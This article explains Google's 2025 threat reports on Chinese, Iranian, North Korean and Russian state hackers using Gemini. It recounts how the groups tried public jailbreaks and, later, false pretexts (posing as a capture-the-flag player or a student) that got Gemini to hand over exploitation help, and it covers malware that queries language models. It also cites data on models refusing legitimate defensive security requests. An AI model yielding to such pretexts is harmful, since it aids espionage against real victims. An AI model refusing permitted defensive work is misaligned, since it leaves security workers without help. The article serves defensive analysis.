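# How state-backed hacking groups used Gemini, according to Google's November 2025 threat report

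## Background: how Google tracks these groups, and what it had found by January 2025

Gemini is Google's family of large language models and also the name of its chatbot. On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described how government-backed hackers tied to China, Iran and North Korea had asked Gemini for help with phishing, malware and break-ins, and how some had lied about who they were to get it. The report updated the same team's longer study from January 2025, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). Almost all the public evidence on the subject comes from Google, which holds the prompts and decides what to publish. Readers therefore need to know how Google concludes that a user is a government hacker, and which users it cannot see.

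### The team and its labels

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) combines two older teams, Mandiant Intelligence and Google's Threat Analysis Group. Mandiant is a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins at other organisations. GTIG tracks government hackers, serious criminals and covert influence campaigns that threaten Google, its users or its customers.

These analysts use "group" to mean a cluster of activity. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, defines groups this way, and notes that two organisations' versions of the same group may overlap only in part. Analysts see servers, malware and habits, and infer the people behind them. GTIG gives a cluster in the early stages of investigation a UNC number (for "uncategorized"). A state-backed group it knows better may have an APT number (for "advanced persistent threat"), and a few names begin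 with TEMP. When GTIG sees a link to China but names no particular group, it writes "China-nexus".

Google Threat Intelligence also grades its confidence in an attribution. Its customer help page, *Suspected Attribution*, defines three levels. "Confirmed" means full confidence that activity belongs to a named group, "suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "possible association" means low confidence, sometimes based on a single overlap. GTIG does not attach these grades to the Gemini accounts it writes about, although it does describe one actor in the November report as a "suspected" China-nexus actor.

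The names themselves are a nuisance, since every security firm has its own. The Hacker News (2025) notes that APT42 overlaps with clusters that others track as Charming Kitten and Mint Sandstorm. GTIG added another layer in July 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced the separate labels of its two parent teams with two-word names, the second word standing for a country or type of actor. The groups that the November 2025 report names in connection with AI models are these:

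| Label in November 2025 | Country | Google's other label at the time | Google's name since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT41 | China | none given | SPIRE CASTLE |
| APT42 | Iran | CALANQUE | CALANQUE ION |
| TEMP.Zagros | Iran | MUDDYCOAST | MUDDY ION |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | MASAN | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE |
| UNC4899 | North Korea | PUKCHONG | not on the published list |
| APT28 | Russia | FROZENLAKE | LAKE RELIC |

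### The stages of an attack

GTIG sorts its findings by stage of the "attack lifecycle", the sequence of steps in an intrusion. Mandiant's version, described in Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle*, has eight stages. The right-hand column below adds an example of chatbot help for each stage, drawn from state-backed groups' requests to Gemini, as reported in the January study. GTIG grouped those requests under different headings, so the match with Mandiant's stages is approximate.

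| Stage | What the attacker does | Example of help from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reconnaissance | Researches the target's systems and staff | Finding the domain names of government agencies |
| Initial compromise | Gets malicious code running on a first machine, often through a deceptive email | Putting a message into fluent English |
| Establish foothold | Installs a backdoor to keep control of that machine | Writing code that detects an analyst's test environment, so that malware can avoid it |
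| Escalate privileges | Obtains passwords or wider rights | Explaining whether a known tool can extract a Windows 11 password |
| Internal reconnaissance | Explores the network from inside | Supplying a command that lists administrators' network addresses |
| Move laterally | Spreads to further machines | Fixing garbled Chinese characters in a program for opening shared folders |
| Maintain presence | Adds more ways back in | Explaining how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer |
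| Complete mission | Steals data, or disrupts or destroys systems | Writing a script that saves a mailbox's emails as files |

A system administrator might ask most of these questions on an ordinary day. GTIG's analysts likewise thought the Chinese groups used Gemini the way an IT administrator would to save time.

### Linking a Gemini account to a group

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) already tracks state-backed hacking groups and their infrastructure through "a wide variety of technical signals", which it does not list, and it looks for the same signals in activity on Google's own services. As a hypothetical example, if someone used a server from an earlier intrusion to sign in to a Google account that also uses Gemini, GTIG would have reason to connect the account with whoever ran the intrusion. Once GTIG has made such a connection, analysts examine the account's prompts with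 help from language models.

GTIG relies heavily on a user's identity to judge the purpose of a request. One Chinese group wanted help with Impacket, a Python toolkit for network protocols with many legitimate users, and GTIG judged the purpose malicious because of who was asking. It reasoned similarly about a North Korean group that asked for cover letters and average salaries. Any job seeker might ask for these, but North Korea runs a scheme to place IT workers at Western companies under false identities, and GTIG thought the requests probably served it. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, makes the general point in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter published alongside the November report, where she writes that familiarity with the groups and their campaigns can provide context for recognising misuse (Joyce, 2025).

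If GTIG has tied an account to the wrong group, innocent questions can look sinister. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because GTIG publishes no account data and only fragments of the prompts. The January study offers some reassurance. One North Korean group asked Gemini about organisations it had tried to attack in earlier campaigns, which Google had detected and disrupted. This overlap is what one would expect if the attribution were right, but GTIG does not make clear whether the overlap helped it identify the account.

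This method misses several kinds of use. A hacker with a new account and no known infrastructure behind it would look like any other customer. Google also doesn't have the prompts sent to other companies' models, or to a model on a group's own computers. GTIG detected APT43, a North Korean group, visiting several public AI tools, but could not tell why. The January study covered only the Gemini web application, not the programming interface through which other software calls the model. The matching may also be getting harder. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups seeking anonymous access to models through services that pool many accounts.

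A prompt also reveals more about what a group wanted than about what it did next. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that it better understood how these requests carry over into real operations after the last quarter of 2025, when it saw direct and indirect links between Gemini use and attacks. Most of the evidence in the two 2025 reports predates that quarter.

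### The January 2025 study

The January study, the baseline for later findings, covers activity in 2024, as a Google spokesperson confirmed for TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. GTIG found that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and gave counts for four of those countries: over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian.

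Those counts add up to a little over 40 groups, the figure SC Media reported. Adding the 15 influence-operation groups that GTIG listed separately, which use propaganda and fake personas, gives the 57 in The Hacker News's headline. Neither number is a full total, because GTIG gave no counts for the other countries. It also published only shares and rankings, not the number of accounts or prompts.

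Iranian hacking groups used Gemini the most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of their use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* describes APT42 as targeting military and political figures in countries such as the US and Israel. The group used Gemini to look into defence experts and to write and translate phishing material. But it spent most of its effort on publicly known software flaws, asking, for instance, for a list of the critical ones from 2023.

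Russian groups made little use of Gemini, and most of what they did looked harmless. One group, however, asked for help rewriting public malware in another programming language and adding encryption to some code. GTIG did not know why Russian use was so low, but suggested that the hackers might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian tools, running models themselves, or preferring another Western chatbot. Under any of these explanations, Russian groups could have been using AI heavily in 2024 without GTIG seeing it, so their low use of Gemini is weak evidence of how much they used AI overall.

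One of GTIG's two main conclusions was that the groups had become more productive without gaining new capabilities. They could already fix code, research targets and known flaws, translate, and write, but Gemini made this work faster. GTIG compared the benefit for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. Less skilled hackers could also learn from Gemini.

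SC Media pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI had reported similar, limited use of ChatGPT by Iranian, Chinese, North Korean and Russian groups a year earlier. Their report lends some support to Google's findings because it covers a different service. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point also told TechTarget that his company's findings matched Google's.

The other conclusion was that attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards were crude and had failed. Users reworded a request or sent it again. A handful copied "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, from public web pages and added their own instruction at the end. One group did this to request code that would encode the text of a file and write it into an executable program. Gemini supplied Python code to convert between two text encodings but withheld the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting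 language. The group then tried a different public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

Gemini refused plainly malicious requests but often answered ones that looked ordinary. It gave a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam, and it gave another North Korean user short snippets for detecting a virtual machine, a common way for malware to detect that it is being analyzed. In a passage about abuse of Google's own products, GTIG wrote that Gemini had produced nothing that could plausibly serve a successful malicious campaign. That claim would be hard to reconcile with these examples if it covered the whole study. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at SentinelLabs, raised this objection at the time, telling TechTarget that attackers have many ways to speed up their work with code that breaks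 no rule. If she is right, a safeguard that judges each request by its wording will miss much of what helps attackers, even if every jailbreak fails.

### The November 2025 report

Ten months later GTIG published its update, an early entry in a series that was still running a year on; the latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November 2026. The November 2025 report has four key findings:

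1. Some malware now calls a language model while it is running, to write commands or to disguise its own code.
2. Hackers use pretexts, false accounts of who they are and why they are asking, to get information that Gemini would otherwise withhold.
3. The underground market in AI tools for crime matured during 2025.
4. State-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China continue to use Gemini at every stage of their operations.

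The second and fourth concern state-backed groups' use of Gemini. The first also involves a state-backed group, Russia's APT28, but its malware used another company's model. Unlike in January, GTIG now reported that a pretext had worked against Gemini's safeguards.

Google Threat Intelligence Group opened the November report by saying that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", but most of the Gemini use in the report does not fit that description. Google based the claim on the malware in its first finding. It wrote that APT42's and UNC1069's use of Gemini resembled the activity it had found in January, when attackers used Gemini for productivity rather than to gain novel capabilities.

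Together, the groups used Gemini at every stage of an attack, but not every group did. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's charts, a China-nexus actor has entries from initial compromise to data theft, while APT42 has entries only under reconnaissance and delivery. The charts also use two schemes for naming the stages, Mandiant's for the China-nexus actors and another for the rest, so it is unwise to compare groups by counting stages.

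The report gives no total for groups, accounts or prompts, and it does not update the January counts by country or APT42's share of Iranian use. Readers outside Google therefore cannot tell from it whether state-backed groups used Gemini more in 2025 than in 2024.

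## 2025: Posing as students and contest players to get past Gemini's refusals

In 2024, a handful of state-backed users tried publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini and failed. The following year, at least one actor had more success by lying about what it was doing. Google Threat Intelligence Group described two such cases in November 2025, one Chinese and one Iranian. It likened the false stories to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information.

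### The Chinese actor and the contest story

GTIG described the first actor only as China-nexus. The actor asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, meaning one that an attacker could already get into. Gemini gave a "safety response", Google's term for a reply in which the model declines a request or withholds detail because the answer could cause harm. Based on GTIG's account, the actor then apparently made the same request but claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a contest in which players legally break into practice systems. This time, Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system.

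The actor seems to have learned from this. According to Joyce, it kept using the CTF story for several weeks to get help with phishing, exploitation and web shells (small programs that an attacker plants on a web server to run commands on it remotely). It opened many of its questions about exploiting particular software and email services with this story, and Gemini advised it on what to do next in the imaginary contest.

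GTIG published none of Gemini's answers, so it is hard to judge how useful they were. "Helpful information that could be misused" could describe anything from a textbook explanation to a working exploit. GTIG said that Gemini gave safety responses during the activity, but not whether any came after the actor adopted the CTF story. The pretext worked at least once, and probably many times, but nobody outside Google can calculate its success rate.

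GTIG also charted what else the actor wanted from Gemini, by stage of attack:

| Stage | What the actor sought |
|---|---|
| Initial compromise | Research on diplomacy and politics in Asia, Africa and Europe; phishing material, and tools for sending it by email and text message; information on whether security products could detect its own tools; a script to find vulnerable mail servers on government domains; better versions of public exploit code; mass exploitation of mail servers |
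| Establish foothold | Malware in five programming languages; a system for controlling malware through the Chinese messaging app WeChat; a script to encrypt data |
| Escalate privileges | Weaknesses in compromised systems; flaws in VirtualCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines |
| Move laterally and maintain presence | Repairs to code that handles WeChat messages; web shells; answers to questions about credentials |
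| Complete mission | Commands to compress recent files, probably ahead of theft; tools to steal email from compromised servers and inboxes; scripts to move data through OneDrive and on to the actor's own servers |

Much of this concerns email. The actor looked for government servers running Roundcube or Zimbra, two webmail packages that organisations can host themselves. It wanted to break into mail servers in bulk and copy the mail, using "n-day" flaws, which are publicly known but not yet patched by some owners. Together with the research on diplomacy, the interest in government email looks much more like espionage than ordinary crime.

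The actor also asked for a way to scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and extract extra location information from Bluetooth signals on mobile devices. GTIG did not explain the purpose of this request, though it thought the WeChat code was probably part of a system for controlling infected Android phones.

The chart lists "mass exploitation of email servers" among the actor's uses of Gemini, but this does not establish that the exploitation took place. GTIG gave no number of servers or victims and did not say what Gemini contributed. The best sign of real break-ins is GTIG's inference, from the actor's questions about credentials, that the actor had remote access to several compromised organisations. The chart also does not distinguish the requests that came with the CTF story from those that needed no story.

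### The Iranian group and the university project

The second case involves TEMP.Zagros, the Iranian group that other firms usually call MuddyWater. It breaks in with phishing emails, often sent from hijacked corporate accounts, which makes them more believable. It used to rely on publicly available hacking tools, but by late 2025 it was building its own, including web shells and a Python command-and-control (C2) server for directing compromised machines. GTIG regarded this as a step up for the group.

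TEMP.Zagros used Gemini for research to support this work and triggered safety responses. It then tried posing as a student with a final university project or as the author of a paper or article on cybersecurity.

GTIG wrote that the group used these pretexts "to bypass security guardrails", which describes a purpose and perhaps a result. But it gave no example of Gemini refusing a request and then answering it, as it did in the Chinese case. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the group used Gemini to develop the web shells and the C2 server, while Google wrote more narrowly that the group used Gemini for research that supported malware development. The group may well have received useful help, but the published evidence does not establish that the student story was the reason.

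The group's worst mistake was asking Gemini for help with its own script. The script waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them, and carried out commands to transfer files or run programs on the machine. The group had written its C2 server's domain name and the encryption key directly into the code, so it gave both to Google when it asked for help.

Defenders can search network logs for machines that have contacted the domain, and they may be able to use the key to read traffic they have captured. GTIG did not say whether it did either, only that the exposed details helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign and gave it a direct view of the group's tools and infrastructure. GTIG also did not say whether Gemini fixed the script or whether the group was still posing as a student at the time.

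Attackers who use another company's model risk revealing their work to that company. This programmer pasted broken code into Gemini to get help with it, and Google, which runs Gemini, also tracks hackers.

In the summary of its findings, GTIG combines the two cases, referring to actors who posed as students in a CTF competition or as cybersecurity researchers. Joyce described them in much the same way. In the detailed accounts, a Chinese actor posed as a CTF player, with no mention of being a student, and an Iranian group posed as students, with no contest involved. Neither clearly posed as professional researchers, although the Iranian group came close with its cybersecurity paper. GTIG gave a clearer example in February 2026, when it described a Chinese group using that persona. The difference matters because GTIG says in the summary that all these pretexts persuaded Gemini to release information,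 but the detailed accounts show this happening only with the CTF story.

### Why the wording of a request cannot settle it

The Chinese actor's questions looked like ordinary CTF questions, so making Gemini refuse more of them would risk turning away real contestants. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that the same prompts would have been benign coming from a real contestant, and said it was still studying such differences to balance Gemini's usefulness with security. It did not say how it decides what Gemini should refuse, or how often Gemini refuses people who are telling the truth.

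There are many such people, and Google has encouraged them to use AI. In August 2025 it ran a CTF with Airbus at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025) reported in *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* that nearly 500 participants completed the introductory challenges, and that 23% of participants were using AI for security work for the first time. The organisers offered several language models as assistants, including Sec-Gemini, Google's experimental security model. 77% of respondents found Sec-Gemini very or extremely helpful. An assistant that treated every mention of a CTF as false would have been of little use to these participants.

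A different student contest gives some idea of how stricter refusals could hinder legitimate security work. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition and found that the models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. They refused no requests for help with reading logs, which rarely sound like hacking.

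These figures come from tests of three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but not Gemini. They also include vague, generic answers as refusals, so the share of students who got a flat "no" was smaller. But these students were doing defensive work. CTF players spend much of their time attacking practice systems, so they would probably be refused more often under the same rules.

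When students stated a legitimate purpose in a prompt, such as membership of a defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise. The refusal rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded prompts to remove the explanation, so the difference probably isn't only due to students explaining themselves mainly when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts, or to take them as a sign that the request is sensitive.

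Gemini made the opposite error by accepting a false claim. Neither error is surprising, because anyone can type a claim about who they are, and the claim alone doesn't prove it. If Google trains Gemini to discount the CTF story, honest contestants will lose help, and the next attacker can make up a different story. Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, while an employer's rules may prevent a defender from doing so.

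Campbell and colleagues want models to consider authorisation, which is explicit and auditable in professional security work. That could help a company's security team, whose employer can vouch for it, but it would help less for a student practising alone at home with nobody to vouch for them.

### What the history of an account can add

A provider can see more than one prompt from the same user. On its own, the Chinese actor's question about a vulnerable system fits the CTF story, but it fits much less well when the same user is also looking for vulnerable mail servers on government domains, preparing phishing texts and writing tools to empty inboxes. CTF players work on machines set up by the organisers and have no need to steal a ministry's email. Some of these requests might have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers them all. GTIG can also compare an account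 with the servers and habits of groups it already tracks, which a classifier reading a single prompt cannot do.

This kind of evidence would not count against honest contestants, because their histories would match their claims, but it takes time to build up. Google had little evidence at the first CTF request unless it had already linked the account to a known group, and it has not said when it made that link. iTnews pointed out that disabling accounts after detection leaves a window in which attackers can get something useful. Gemini also refuses requests immediately, but the attacker used the CTF story for several weeks, which suggests that the window can be long. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts also leaves less history in each.

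Google has said little publicly about how it looks for such patterns. When iTnews asked how the company monitors the use of Gemini, a spokesperson listed measures such as classifiers for prompt injection, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for user confirmation. Those measures mainly protect users from instructions hidden in an email or web page, and would do little to expose a user who gives a plausible but false reason for a request.

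Anthropic's experience also supports looking at patterns of activity. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Their sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed them, but the campaign was already under way by then.

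Providers can also give a weaker answer instead of refusing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* describes how Anthropic's Fable system passes any cybersecurity query it detects to a less capable model. Anthropic also requires that queries to Fable be kept for 30 days so it can look for misuse. This gives the company time to notice patterns that no single query reveals, but honest security researchers who use Fable also get weaker help and have their questions stored.

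## 2025: What each group used Gemini for

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described seven state-backed actors using Gemini, including the contest player and the Iranian "students". The other five wanted help with code, phishing and systems they did not know well, and GTIG did not mention them telling Gemini false stories. The table covers those five and the Russian group APT28, whose malware used a different model.

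| Group | Country | Stage | Help sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT41 | China | Installation; command and control (C2) | Code for its own C2 software; ways to disguise code |
| Suspected China-nexus actor | China | Initial compromise through to data theft | Attacking database servers; exploring cloud and virtual systems; collecting files and email |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | Reconnaissance; delivery | Research on cryptocurrency wallets; messages to targets; a fake software update; code to steal cryptocurrency |
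| UNC4899 | North Korea | Preparation | Writing code; researching exploits; improving tools |
| APT42 | Iran | Reconnaissance; delivery | Phishing messages; translation; a tool for searching personal data |
| APT28 | Russia | Collecting files on infected machines | Windows commands, from Qwen2.5-Coder and not from Gemini |

"Delivery" means getting a lure or malware to the target. The stages for UNC4899 and APT28 are inferred from GTIG's descriptions, and the others come from its charts.

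### China

Throughout August 2025, APT41 asked Gemini for help with programs in the programming languages C++ and Go, including a C2 framework that the group called OSSTUN. It also asked about two publicly available libraries for obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or recognise. Because it asked about particular libraries, the group had probably already chosen a method and wanted help making it work.

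GTIG did not say whether APT41 finished OSSTUN or used it against anyone. The group attacks both phones and computers, and it has used open online forums to lure people to malicious sites and apps, but GTIG tied none of the August requests to a particular attack. (The Hacker News mistakenly called APT41 Iranian in its coverage.)

The suspected China-nexus actor had broader interests. It wanted help with attacking Microsoft database servers, planting web shells, running malware on Macs, searching email inboxes and moving files to cloud storage. GTIG drew attention to its questions about three technologies that it apparently did not know well:

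- Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out servers in the cloud
- vSphere, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on a company's own hardware
- Kubernetes, a system for managing applications spread over many machines

The Amazon requests are the best evidence that this actor was inside a victim's systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that the actor had shown access to session tokens, temporary credentials that let someone use an account without its password. The actor asked Gemini how to use them, presumably to get deeper into the victim's systems or to steal data. GTIG did not identify the victim or say whether the tokens worked.

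A chatbot probably helps a competent hacker most with unfamiliar systems. An intruder who knows Windows well may break into a company and find that the valuable data is in Kubernetes. Before chatbots, the intruder would have had to read the manual or find a colleague who knew the system, and stolen credentials can expire in the meantime. Gemini's answers may contain nothing that isn't in the manual, but getting them in minutes could let the intruder reach the data in time.

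### North Korea

UNC1069 steals cryptocurrency. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) reports that the group has been active since at least 2018 and that, since at least 2023, it has shifted from traditional finance towards cryptocurrency exchanges, software developers and venture capital funds. GTIG described enough of the group's requests to Gemini for readers to follow one campaign through most of its stages. GTIG did not date the individual requests, so they appear here in the order of a typical theft.

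The group asked about cryptocurrency and about where wallet applications store their data. A wallet application holds the secret keys that control someone's coins, often in files on that person's computer. A thief who knows where those files are can write malware to steal them. GTIG's chart also lists questions about companies that rent out virtual servers and about the best programming language and tools for a C2 server.

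The group also needed to win the trust of the wallets' owners. It used Gemini to write, in Spanish, work-related excuses, requests to reschedule meetings, and messages about cryptocurrency. The group's method involves a lot of ordinary conversation. In an intrusion that Inman and Hernandez describe, UNC1069 wrote to the victim from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account, built a rapport, and then sent a link for booking a 30-minute video call. A clumsy message in the victim's language could ruin such a scheme. GTIG thought the Spanish messages showed how attackers can reach people whose language they do not speak, though it did not report any Spanish-speaking victims.

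For the later stages of its campaign, UNC1069 tried to get instructions that posed as a software update and would trick users into giving up their passwords. It also tried to develop code to steal cryptocurrency. GTIG wrote only that the group "attempted" these things, so it is unclear whether Gemini refused to write the theft code, wrote code that failed, or wrote code that worked. GTIG also named no victim and no stolen sum, so its report doesn't show what the campaign achieved.

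GTIG also reported that UNC1069 used deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install a supposed Zoom software kit, which was really a backdoor that GTIG calls BIGMACHO. GTIG described this as going beyond the group's misuse of Gemini and did not name the tool that made the deepfakes. Inman and Hernandez mention a claim by the security firm Kaspersky that an overlapping group altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the intrusion that Inman and Hernandez investigated, the victim reported seeing an apparent deepfake of a chief executive during the call, but they could not recover forensic evidence that AI had produced it.

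GTIG published much less about UNC4899, also known as TraderTraitor, a group known for supply chain compromise, which means breaking into a supplier to reach its customers. The group used Gemini to develop code, research exploits and improve its tools. GTIG inferred from the exploit research that the group was probably preparing to attack modern browsers and edge devices, such as the firewalls and VPN gateways that sit between a company's network and the internet. GTIG did not say which flaws the group studied or whether any exploit resulted.

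In a PDF copy of the report, every entry in the chart for UNC4899 also appears in the chart for the suspected China-nexus actor. This looks like a layout error, so the chart is not good evidence that UNC4899 asked about Kubernetes or Amazon tokens. More detail on UNC4899 would be useful, because Inman and Hernandez judge that it had a bigger impact on cryptocurrency heists in 2025 than UNC1069 did.

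### Iran

APT42, the heaviest Iranian user of Gemini in the January study, was still using it for phishing. The group wrote messages that often impersonated people at well-known think tanks and used event invitations, security technology or geopolitics as bait. It also used Gemini to translate articles and messages with specialised vocabulary, and to continue its research into Israeli defence.

APT42 also tried to build a tool it called a "Data Processing Agent", which would turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The group wanted to use it to link a phone number to its owner, track a person's travel patterns, and list people who shared certain attributes. APT42 gave Gemini the schemas for several types of data. A schema describes how a database is organised, such as which table contains phone numbers and which contains travel dates, so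 a model can use it to write queries that combine tables.

The agent would help the group exploit information it already has, perhaps about a great many people, whereas a phishing email helps it obtain information from one target at a time. Large collections of stolen or purchased records are hard to use without someone who can write queries. If the agent worked, an intelligence officer with no technical training could ask who owns a phone and where that person has travelled, and then look for similar people. GTIG's chart lists the agent under reconnaissance and includes the phrase "persons of interest", which suggests that it would help the group choose or study people to target.

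APT42's history makes this more worrying. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT42* describes a group that has conducted espionage and surveillance since at least 2015. Mandiant suspects that the group works for the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and notes that it has monitored domestic threats and individuals of interest to the government. A database that makes dissidents easy to find could put them in more danger than another suspicious email would.

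The agent is technically ordinary, since many businesses use language models to query their own databases. GTIG did not say where APT42's data came from, how many people it covered, or whether the agent ever worked. It mentioned schemas but did not say whether the group also gave Gemini any records. A model can write a query from the schema alone, so Google could see what kinds of data a group holds without learning whose data it is.

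### Russia

The November report names no Russian hacking group as a user of Gemini, but iTnews opened its story by listing Russia among the countries whose state-backed hackers misused the model in 2025. The confusion probably comes from APT28's malware.

Ukraine's national computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) had already described this malware in July 2025. CERT-UA reported in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) that attackers posing as a ministry representative had sent it to Ukrainian government bodies from a compromised email account. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG, while GTIG calls it PROMPTSTEAL. GTIG attributed its use to APT28 without qualification, but CERT-UA linked the attacks to the group only with "moderate confidence".

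PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image-generation program. While the user generates images, it sends prewritten prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model hosted on the platform Hugging Face. It uses the prompts to get Windows commands that collect details about the computer and copy the user's documents into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it receives without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server. GTIG thought the malware probably used stolen access tokens to reach Hugging Face.

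PROMPTSTEAL's method of getting commands from a model is new, and it keeps them out of the malware file, where a security scanner might look for them. But the commands do nothing unusual. A programmer could have written them into the file in advance, and they would have worked without an internet connection to a model.

What Google can see and stop depends on which model hackers use. Billy Leonard, tech lead at GTIG, told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025) that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but he was concerned that hackers who download open models might be able to weaken the safeguards on those models. APT28's PROMPTSTEAL malware relied on an outside platform rather than a downloaded model, so the platform could still cut off its access.

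### Influence operations

People running influence campaigns also used Gemini for research, translation and writing, as they had in 2024. Some asked for help with articles or with tools to automate parts of their work. GTIG did not find the articles in circulation or any evidence that the automation succeeded. It judged that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough.

### Have attackers moved beyond productivity gains?

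GTIG's claim that attackers' use of AI has changed is based on their deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", not on what state-backed groups asked Gemini. GTIG described the activity of the suspected China-nexus actor, UNC1069, APT42 and the influence campaigns as similar to what it had reported in January. UNC4899 is a partial exception, because GTIG discussed it under a heading about attempts to develop "novel capabilities". But the UNC4899 requests that GTIG listed were for coding, exploit research and better tools, which resemble what other groups wanted in 2024.

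GTIG listed five malware families:

| Malware | Role of AI | GTIG's status | Who made or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder writes commands to collect information and files | Observed in operations | APT28 |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for passwords and other secrets | Observed in operations | Not named |
| FRUITSHELL | Built-in prompts try to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations | Not named; the code is public |
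| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the malware to evade antivirus software | Experimental | Unknown, possibly criminals |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts to find, steal and encrypt files | Experimental | Researchers at New York University |

GTIG named a state-backed user for only one of the five. PROMPTLOCK was an academic prototype, as iTnews pointed out, so it is poor evidence of what attackers are doing. Only PROMPTFLUX called Gemini, and GTIG found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's network or device.

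Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) dismissed the samples as easy to detect and the attention they received as hype. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) reports that Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, thought the discoveries "pretty minor". According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that PROMPTFLUX's author had assumed Gemini would know how to evade antivirus software, and had included nothing to ensure that each new version differed from the last or even worked. The author had also switched off the self-rewriting function.

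Others pointed to practical weaknesses in the malware. Martin Kraemer of the security firm KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. David Sancho of Trend Micro said that malware relying on another company's model stops working when that company cuts off its access. Its calls to the model can also reveal it on a network where nobody else uses that service.

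"Fail to work" is too sweeping for all five, though these are good reasons not to panic. GTIG saw three of them in real operations, and CERT-UA independently described attacks with PROMPTSTEAL. But GTIG did not report how often Qwen's commands worked or how many documents APT28 obtained. The attackers evidently thought the malware was worth trying, but their using it doesn't show that it succeeded.

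Google's staff were also more cautious than the opening claim. GTIG called this kind of malware "still nascent". John Hultquist, its chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and Leonard told Axios that there was no reason to panic. Joyce wrote on the day of the report that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, which fits the evidence better than the report's statement that they were deploying it.

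Part of the dispute is over what counts as "novel". PROMPTSTEAL's way of getting commands was new to GTIG, but its thefts were of a familiar kind. The information one actor sought about Kubernetes was not new, but it may have let that actor attack systems it could not have handled before. GTIG counts this as productivity, though a company whose data is in Kubernetes may not care much whether an attacker has become faster or more capable. GTIG also did not measure productivity, for example by estimating how many hours Gemini saved or how many more attacks a group could carry out.

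Inman and Hernandez later described the November report as documenting UNC1069's move from productivity gains to "novel AI-enabled lures". The lures must be the deepfakes, since Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had put the group's use of Gemini in the productivity category. In February 2026, GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Stronger evidence of novelty came that May, when Google reported the first case it had found of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an exploit for a previously unknown flaw) that it believed AI had helped to develop.

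## November 2025 to November 2026: What Google shut down and what followed

In response to the misuse it reported in November 2025, Google disabled accounts and other resources that the groups were using. It also changed Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests or answers for misuse. At least one of the groups was using Gemini again in 2026.

### Closures, actor by actor

Google Threat Intelligence Group announced most of the closures in its November 2025 report, usually in a sentence or two at the end of each case.

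| Actor | What Google said it disabled | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| China-nexus contest player | Assets | Gemini also gave safety responses |
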